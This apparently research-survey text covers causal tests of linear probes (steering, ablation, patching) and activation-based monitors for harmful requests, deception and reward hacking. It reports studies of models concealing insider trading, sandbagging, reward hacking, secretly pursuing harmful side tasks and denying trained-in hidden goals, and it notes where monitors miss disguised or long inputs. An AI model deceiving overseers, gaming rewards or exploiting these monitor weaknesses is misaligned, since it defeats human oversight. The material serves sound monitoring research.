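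## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read the right position, beat every text baseline, and still pick up a signal that has no effect on what the model does. Suppose two numbers in an activation both equal 1 when the model is about to decline and −1 when it is about to agree, and the later layers use only the first. A probe that puts all its weight on the second number predicts every choice correctly, but changing that number would not affect the choice. Because the two numbers are always equal, prediction accuracy can't show which one the model uses. To find out, a researcher has to change one of them and see what the model does.

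In a real activation, let g be the vector that lists how much the gap between the model's scores for "No" and "Yes" grows when each number rises slightly. Adding a vector v with strength α then changes the gap by roughly

α(g·v)

and the decision flips once this change outweighs the gap the model started with. The formula holds only for small changes, but it shows the problem. The probe's accuracy doesn't depend on g, so a perfect probe can have a direction for which g·v is zero.

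In the example, the difference between the two classes' average activations is (2, 2). Adding it changes the number that the model uses and so flips the choice, while adding the probe's own direction, (0, 1), does not. This is a good reason to steer with the difference in averages as well as with the probe's weights.

### A steering test step by step

1. On training prompts, record activations at the generation point and subtract the average for "agreed" from the average for "declined". This gives v.
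2. Generate responses to new prompts without any change, and sort the prompts by the model's decision.
3. Generate again while adding αv to the residual stream at one layer, at or before the generation point. Try several strengths, pushing refusals towards agreement and agreements towards refusal.
4. Generate again with the direction removed.
5. Count how often the decision flips, and count unreadable responses separately.
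6. Repeat the steering with α = 0, with random vectors, and with directions learned for unrelated tasks, all of the same length as v.

To remove a direction, one can replace the activation h with

h′ = h − (u·h − m)u

where u is v scaled to length 1 and m is the average of u·h over the training prompts. Many studies use m = 0. If u·h is usually around 5, though, setting it to 0 is a strong push to one side, and a flip might come from that push.

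Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations shows that the choice can respond to it, though perhaps only at values that never occur in normal use. Removing the direction tests whether the model's ordinary choice depends on it.

In a simple example of the set-up, *From Behavior to Mechanism* computes the vector from half of its 100 prompts and steers on the other half, using greedy decoding so that sampling can't cause differences. A run at α = 0 checks whether the steering software reproduces the original responses. This run matters even more with sampling, because a prompt that the model declines in 90% of rollouts will flip 10% of the time without any steering.

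The study adds its vector at every token, as many others do. This is convenient but makes flips harder to interpret, because the vector also acts at the position that produces the answer and may only make one answer word more likely. Steering only at the generation point doesn't fully solve this. In the last layers, a direction may just make the model write "No" next, so adding it will produce "No" whether or not the model had decided anything earlier. A flip is more informative when it is caused at an early layer or many tokens before the answer.

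The vector can also encode words from the answer if the researcher computes it from finished responses. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors made from prompts alone, from prompts with answers, and from answers alone. Only vectors made from prompts alone are suitable for a claim about a decision.

### What to compare the flips with

Steering a model hard enough in any direction damages its computation. With two possible answers, a model reduced to guessing changes its answer about half the time, so a flip rate of 50% may reflect only guessing. The flip rate also depends on whether responses with no readable answer are counted. If 60 of 100 steered responses have no readable answer and 30 of the other 40 have flipped, the flip rate is 75% of the readable responses but 30% of all responses.

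Random directions of equal length are a weak control for this damage. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has only 1/64 (1/√4,096) of the most effective direction's effect on the gap. Activations mostly vary along far fewer directions, and a vector learned for another task is more likely to lie among them, which makes it a stronger control. If that vector flips decisions as often as v does, v's effect isn't specific to the decision.

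Esakkiraja and colleagues ran this second comparison on their tool-calling models. Their vector is the difference between the average activations for "tool" and "no tool" just before the first word of reasoning. On 100 held-out requests for each direction of steering, the strongest push flipped the following shares:

| Model and benchmark | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
|---|---|---|
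| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar length that separates true from false statements flipped no decisions, which is good evidence that the effect is specific to tool calls. In one case, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. When steered, it generates arguments for setting the volume to 100, then does so.

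Steering is weaker evidence that the model had decided before it began to reason, because the researchers added the vector while the model processed the prompt and again at every token it wrote, including its reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its decision less often with reasoning switched off (29% instead of 62% for added calls on When2Call), perhaps because the vector then had fewer tokens to act on.

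### Patching and blocking

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. One could take the generation-point activation from a prompt the model declines and insert it while the model processes a prompt it would otherwise accept. If the model then declines, the inserted activation was enough to change the decision.

Patching the whole vector transfers everything in it, including the topic, so it tests whether the position and layer matter but not whether the probe's direction does. At the generation point, patching the last layer's vector always transfers the next token, because the model computes that token from this vector alone. Patching before the first layer does nothing, because the vector there contains only the template token that both prompts share. The interesting result is therefore the layer at which the decision starts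 to transfer. A narrower version patches only the component along v and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Patching can also distinguish an activation's effect on the next word from its effect on a later answer. When Han and colleagues replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's, the next name changed, but the eventual answer hardly did.

Attention blocking gives chosen positions zero attention weight, as the causal mask does for future tokens, so no information passes directly from them to later positions. If the decision changes, it depended on information from the blocked positions.

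| Result | What one can conclude |
|---|---|
| Adding v flips decisions and control vectors don't | The choice responds to this direction |
| Removing v changes decisions and removing control directions doesn't | The ordinary choice depends on this direction |
| Control vectors flip as many decisions as v | The push damages the model, or many directions affect the choice |
| Patching a whole activation transfers the decision | That layer and position hold enough information to change it |
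| Blocking a position changes the decision | The model needs something from that position, perhaps only the answer format |
| Nothing changes | This intervention, at this place and strength, does not control the choice |

### Changing an answer that a probe can predict

The most detailed positive case comes from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026). They gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation at the final colon. The probe's direction is the average activation before a "yes" minus the average before a "no". They shuffled which answer was option A, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

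They also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning, by replacing it with an ellipsis or with a misleading version that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
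| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most overall. One would expect this if the models work out those answers while writing.

On anachronisms, the probe must be detecting something that predicts the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The smallest Qwen model was right only 67.2% of the time, so if the two correct answers are about equally common, a perfect detector of the correct answer would predict the model's answers with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The probe reached 0.988. It could still be detecting a cue in the wording that misleads the model.

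To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, Cox and colleagues added it at one layer to every token the model wrote, pushing the model from the correct answer towards the wrong one. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length, drawn anew for each question and at right angles to the probe's direction. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the control in all five models. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, because random vectors disturbed them less. In the smaller models, the flip rate for random vectors often rose towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

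The model's reasoning after steering gives some idea of how the flips happen. In one example, the model normally calls a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible, but after steering it writes that Messi is a basketball player and calls the sentence plausible. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites the view that a causal account of planning should show effects on both the eventual target and the text that prepares for it. The Messi example fits this view, since steering changed both the argument and the answer.

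In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the model gave the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues argue that the steering must have affected the answer without going through the reasoning. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model had an answer before reasoning, because the steering vector was still being applied when the model wrote its final answer. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer phrase.

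They also argue that coherent false arguments count against a general breakdown, but their own check is less favourable. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, a language-model judge found 108 with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 with coherent arguments from false premises, and 40 with wrong conclusions from true premises. Reasoning was therefore muddled in more than half of the sampled flips, although the sample included strong pushes, which make this more likely.

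The researchers' term "pre-committed answer" seems too strong, even for anachronisms. Misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers for every model, so what the probe detects before the reasoning doesn't determine the answer. It may be better to call it a strong leaning, which the model's own reasoning usually supports.

The result didn't hold for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its probe still scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering flipped barely more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on what they write.

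### Steering that corrected nothing

*Detection Without Correction* reports the opposite outcome. It tests seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions, using probes to predict whether the answer will be wrong. Position 0 is the last prompt token, and position 4 is a few tokens into the answer.

| Model | AUROC at position 0 | AUROC at position 4 | Wrong answers corrected by steering |
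|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0% |

Three of the four larger models score highest before the first output token, but none of the later drops is statistically significant after correcting for the seven models tested (the smallest p-value is 0.012, and the corrected threshold is about 0.007). All the scores are modest. For every model from 410 million parameters up, the model's confidence in its finished answer is a better predictor.

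The steering added the difference between the two classes' average activations at position 0, at one layer and six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations. The paper suggests that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that steering at a single position may be too weak.

A third possibility is that counting corrections missed the vector's effect. The same vector served every question, so it could not contain the missing fact for each one. If it represented the model's uncertainty and the model used that signal, steering might make the model guess more boldly or decline to answer, and neither would count as a correction. A better test would count how often the model changes its answer or says it doesn't know.

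The 0% correction rate is also suspicious. It stayed at 0% even when the models sampled their answers, although sampling again should correct at least a few wrong answers by luck. The paper doesn't report how often steering changed the text at all, so the steering or the scoring could be faulty.

### Readable information with little effect

Comparing a model at different points in training is another way to separate what a probe can read from what the model uses. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. A probe for the target answer reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 by step 1,000 of 143,000 in every model. At that stage, the largest model's own output scores separated the answers with an AUROC of only 0.524, which rose to 0.909 by the end of training. So the probe succeeded long before the model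 could use the information to answer. But a model has learned very little that early in training, and the probe may have relied mainly on the wording of the prompts.

Xun then added the probe's direction and measured the average change e in the model's score for the right answer. Random directions of the same length gave a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for comparison:

z = (e − μ)/σ

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, z was between −2 and 2. Chance alone would put about two outside that range. Of the five outside it, four were negative and came in the first 2,000 steps, and one was positive.

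The "lag" in Xun's title therefore refers to a lag over training and doesn't show when a trained model decides within a response. No push of unit length changed the answer's score by more than 0.016. But random pushes typically changed it by about 0.03 in the two largest models, so the test would have missed a smaller effect there.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced probe scores back to the parts of the model that produce them. They used a tool that approximates each layer's computation with a small set of active features. For each prompt, they found the features that raise a probe's score and those that raise the score of the most likely next token, then switched off the features that appeared in only one of the two groups.

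For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, switching off the probe-only features reduced the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Switching off the token-only features changed the next token every time and left the probe's score almost the same. The researchers had picked the token-only features for supporting that token, which partly guarantees the second result. The first result is more informative because it shows that a probe can depend on computation that isn't necessary for the next token.

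The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where switching off the probe-only features changed 25% of next tokens. These probes also detect properties of the text, such as toxicity in a quoted insult, which need not determine the next word. A probe for a decision might overlap much more with the features that produce the answer.

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had language models answer yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained probes to predict the correct answer from the tokens of the text and, separately, from the output tokens. Across models, tasks and prompts, the output-token probes tended to be more accurate when the models themselves were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.62), but the text-token probes did not (−0.15).

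This may only be text leakage from the written "yes" or "no", even though it looks like evidence that information near the output drives behaviour. Agreement between the probe and the model was highest in the early layers, where an activation still mostly reflects the word at its own position, which suggests leakage.

Their attention blocking avoids that problem. Accuracy fell by 58 points when the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction, but by only 4 when they blocked just the text being judged. The models therefore seem to need the instruction far more when they answer than when they process the text. But accuracy had been about 66%, so the full block left it near 8%, well below the 50% that random yes/no answers would get. Most responses must have stopped being "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of formatting cues contributes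 to the 58-point drop.

### Why a failed intervention doesn't show that there was no decision

The simplest reason for a null result is that the intervention never worked. Kirin checked for this when steering a model towards correct answers. Steering at zero strength reproduced the normal output exactly, stronger steering had larger effects, and an effect lasted about 32 tokens. Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing the direction, including the probe's weights, the difference in averages and three trained methods. All of them changed the output, but none consistently improved success on new questions. The checks make this null result much more informative than it would be without them.

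An intervention can work without its effect showing up in the measurement. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steers a model in a setting where, even without steering, it never answers a rival truthfully, so the experiment could not detect steering that makes the model less truthful. The paper also points out that effects can cancel. If a direction represents "the statement is true", adding it could make the model's answers more honest for true statements and less honest for false ones, with no change on average.

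The layer where a probe is most accurate may be the wrong layer to steer. In one test on speech recognition models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.004) between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there. The probe worked best at layer 9, and steering worked best at layer 23. In another test the correlation was 0.64, so probe accuracy is sometimes a useful guide to where to steer.

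The direction that best separates the classes may not be the best one for steering the model. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicting instructions, the best-separating direction scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of steering success and caused refusals and repetition, while the average of four separate probes' directions scored above 0.45. Testing only the first would have made the signal look almost irrelevant to the model's choice. A model may also represent a choice in several directions or layers, so that if one is removed, the others still produce the same answer.

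A study of secrets shows that an average can misleadingly suggest no effect even when information does affect the output. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in Qwen3-8B's instructions, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. By checking which PIN made a list most probable, they could tell from a single list which of four PINs was present, or that there was none, 77.2% of the time (chance is 20%). So the PIN changes the numbers the model writes.

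A linear probe at the first generated token recovered the PIN's first digit with 97.8% accuracy on PINs the probe wasn't trained on, and the best probes for the four digits averaged about 80%. Because the PIN is in the prompt, these results show that the model carries the digits forward but don't show that it has made a decision.

The intervention used a vector equal to the difference between average activations with and without a PIN. It added the vector when no PIN was present and removed it when one was. Averaged over all PINs, layers and strengths, the effect on detection was close to zero. But adding the vector for the PIN 8675 at layer 20 raised detection by 80 percentage points, and removing the vector for 7061 at the same layer lowered it by 50 points.

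Neither figure is a fair summary, because the average includes many layers and strengths at which nobody would expect an effect, and the two large effects are the most extreme of many attempts. A fairer test would choose the layer and strength using some PINs and measure the effect on others. Still, the lists of numbers show that the model uses the PIN, whereas a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that it doesn't.

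## When reading the finished response is the right choice

A company that wants to block harmful responses only needs to know whether a response is harmful, not when the model settled on it or which internal signal led to it. If a word in the response shows whether it is harmful, the probe can use that word as evidence.

People who build such monitors have good practical reasons to read the whole response. The probe doesn't have to predict words the model hasn't sampled yet, so sampling doesn't limit its accuracy the way it limits a generation-point probe's. It can also use the part of the text where the harm appears, which may be one line near the end. And it adds very little computation, because the model already computes the activations when it reads or writes the text.

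*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives figures for the computation required. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe on every layer takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion at the usual two operations per parameter, or roughly 20,000 times as many. The probes in that study read the user's message and the model's reply together and look for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), they performed about as well as fine-tuned language-model classifiers, with every threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

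What a probe may read depends on the question, and so does the baseline it needs.

| Question | Positions the probe may read | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Is this request or response harmful? | All of the text in question | A language model that reads the same text |
| Do the retrieved documents support this answer? | Documents, question and answer | The same kind of probe given only the answer |
| Does the model believe what it has just written? | The whole response, or a follow-up question after it | A text monitor, and the model's own reply to the follow-up |
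| Should the software stop this response now? | Everything written so far | A text monitor at the same point and the same false-alarm rate |
| Had the model made its choice before writing it? | Nothing after the generation point | The prompt's words and the model's output probabilities |

For monitoring, it isn't a problem if a language model reading the same text does as well as the probe, because the probe uses a tiny fraction of the compute. But a high score on finished responses doesn't show that the probe could have given a warning before the monitored model wrote them. Forecasting an agent's next action is a different and usually harder task.

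### The same statement under two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built deception monitors of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). In one of their training sets, each statement appears twice, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a dishonest one. They trained a logistic regression on the activations over the statement and scored a new response by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens.

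Every statement occurs once in each class, which removes one source of text leakage. A word-counting classifier given only the statements would score exactly 0.5, so the probe can't have learned that liars favour certain words. Any difference in the activations over the statement must have come from the instruction.

The second source is the instruction. A classifier that also saw the instruction could get a perfect score from the word "dishonest", so the probe may have learned little more than that the preceding text asks for dishonesty. The model also doesn't decide to lie in the training examples, because the researchers supplied the statements. If a statement is true, it isn't a lie under either instruction.

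The probe did transfer to situations that look quite different from its training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. It separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat responses, it flagged 95–99% of the deceptive responses. A probe that had learned only the wording of its training instructions would be unlikely to do this well.

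In these tests, however, the honest and deceptive responses no longer have the same wording. Apollo Research's short summary of the work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), reports that GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes when it read the transcripts and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. The researchers had put more effort into tuning the probes than the GPT-4o baseline. The transcripts therefore contained enough information to detect most of the deception, and the results can't show whether the activations added anything.

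The probe also reacts to the subject of a text. It fired far less on everyday responses unrelated to deception, which suggests to Apollo Research that it partly detects "deception-related" text. It also commonly fired by mistake when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. The researchers measured the 1% false-alarm rate on chat data unrelated to deception, where a probe that detects the subject would rarely fire. The rate could be much higher in a service where people often discuss fraud.

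Even an actual false-positive rate of 1%, meaning the probe flags 1% of honest responses, is high when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe catches 95% of those. Out of a million responses, it flags 95 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call their probes promising but "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

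### Which tokens to pool

When a probe can read the whole response, the researcher still has to choose how to combine the tokens. Some evidence favours a plain average. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) had Qwen3-14B read 1,024 picture captions and write 128 tokens imagining each scene. They then tested whether captions of similar-looking pictures also had similar activations, using a separate vision model to measure how alike the pictures were.

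The average activation over all the generated tokens matched the pictures better than the activation at any single token. It scored 0.410 on the measure of agreement, compared with 0.184 for the average over the prompt, even though the prompt contained the whole caption. Averaging activations over the prompt was no better than using the activation at one of its last few tokens. For mathematics problems and proteins too, averages that mixed different parts of the generated text did better than any one part.

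Part of this gain may come from the words the model writes. It recalls facts about the subject and describes the scene, so its response may contain more information about the picture than the caption did. That extra information would help a monitor, but it wouldn't help show that the model had decided early.

The averaging method that best captures meaning isn't necessarily the best for detecting deception, and the choice of method can reverse a result. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained probes for Llama-3.2-3B on Apollo's role-playing examples and tested them on 912 of Apollo's sandbagging examples, which are multiple-choice questions where a model may answer wrongly on purpose. They then replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer without the reasoning.

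| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence seems to help when pooling covers the whole response, which would suggest that the original wording had misled the probe, but it seems to hurt when pooling covers only the last four tokens, which would suggest that the original wording had contained the signal. Each pooling rule had its own trained probe, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, and none of the four scores would be good enough for a monitor. A rule based only on which dataset a question came from scored 0.946. Without that baseline, a researcher might have mistaken a pooling rule that scored 0.9 for a working lie detector.

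### Monitors for cyberattacks and for cheating

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash read every token of the user's input and none of the model's response. They belong here because their label describes the text they read, namely whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. They don't predict whether Gemini would help.

For the text comparison, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gave three Gemini models the same inputs and prompted them to detect attacks. The overall error in this table is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

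| Classifier | Overall error | Attacks missed in very long inputs | Attacks missed after Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13% | 34% |
| Main probe | 2.64% | 3% | 42% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 88% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55% | 42% |
| Linear probe, averaged | 6.18% | 99% | 48% |

The averaged linear probe missed almost every attack in long inputs, where the researchers had surrounded one harmful request with up to a million tokens of harmless code. The harmless tokens diluted the average, as in the coin example. Taking the highest score instead can cause false alarms, since a long text offers many chances for one token to score high by accident. One probe that did this flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. As a compromise, the main probe computes a weighted average within every stretch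 of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

That probe did slightly worse overall than the two larger Gemini models, but at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe clears inputs that score below one threshold and blocks those above another, and the language model judges only the ones in between. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. A cascade also helps with the many false alarms that occur when attacks are rare, because the language model checks the doubtful cases. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. None of the methods was robust against disguised attacks.

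Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors for an agent's own behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as finding the answer key. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of rollouts across three open-weight models and three agent benchmarks. To build a detector, the researchers took the difference between the average activations on simple synthetic code examples with and without cheating.

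The monitors are meant to pause a run while the agent is cheating, when they can read only what it has written so far. That text may already include the cheating. Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning. This is a good reason to run both, but it doesn't show that the probes are better, because any two imperfect monitors will each catch some cases that the other misses. Ranking them fairly requires comparing how many cases each one catches at the same false-alarm rate.

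To find out what the signal represents, the researchers looked for internet text that activates it most. One passage describes processors that manufacturers design to do well in speed tests, and another describes a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These examples are good evidence that the signal has to do with gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the code in the training examples. They also show that it responds when the model only reads about someone else cheating. We could say that a model "knows" it is cheating only if the signal distinguished the model's own cheating from honest work on a task that mentions cheating, such as writing a plagiarism detector.

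### When the text can't settle the question

In most of these comparisons, a language model that reads the text does about as well as the probe. Laboratories still want monitors that read activations, partly because they expect the text to become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team worries about models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

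A probe is worth using if it detects something the text doesn't reveal, but a high score on finished text doesn't show that it does. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and labelled a run deceptive if the agent's report to the user misrepresented what it had seen or done. They replayed runs by Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations. The probe detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.979. GLM-4.7-Flash had only the text of the runs, so the signal must have come from the text. The same is true of the hallucination detector that Rathmayr and colleagues built on an observer model.

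The same probe would make a poor alarm at a strict threshold. When it flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 runs with false claims. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn but catches per run, which makes these rates look better than they are. The benchmark's runs average 16 turns, so a 1% rate per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of honest runs (1 − 0.99^16) if the errors were independent.

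Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, come closer to testing what activations can add. They look for statements that the model itself believes to be false. They train on 163,016 transcripts in which the text, sometimes with the help of common knowledge, is enough to identify a lie. To score a new transcript, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The probe reads this exchange, and the score is the difference between its outputs for the two replies. The exchange uses the same words after every transcript, much like Apollo's identical statements.

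They first tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to pursue a harmful side task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a strict threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one type of probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the language model Kimi K3 did.

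The text monitors didn't see the agent's system prompt, but the agent's activations may carry traces of the secret instruction in it, which could give the probe an unfair advantage. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted the steps before the side task began as negatives, and a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those steps too. So the instruction alone probably doesn't explain the whole result.

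One test used versions of Qwen3.6-27B that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these models denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor had no basis for telling the lie from the true denial. The probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across all eight fine-tuned models, where the honest examples were denials of goals the model didn't have, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997.

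A much simpler method detected lies about as well as the probe in these tests. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as replies to the follow-up question, and it required no training. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, and the probe's was 0.908.

It's also unclear whether the probe detects a belief. One of the eight models steers customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that when the model talks to free users, it may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal. But the fine-tuning taught it to deny the goal only to enterprise customers, so the probe could instead be recognising a denial the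 model was trained to give. One test would be to fine-tune a model to deny a goal it doesn't have and see whether the probe flags that denial too.
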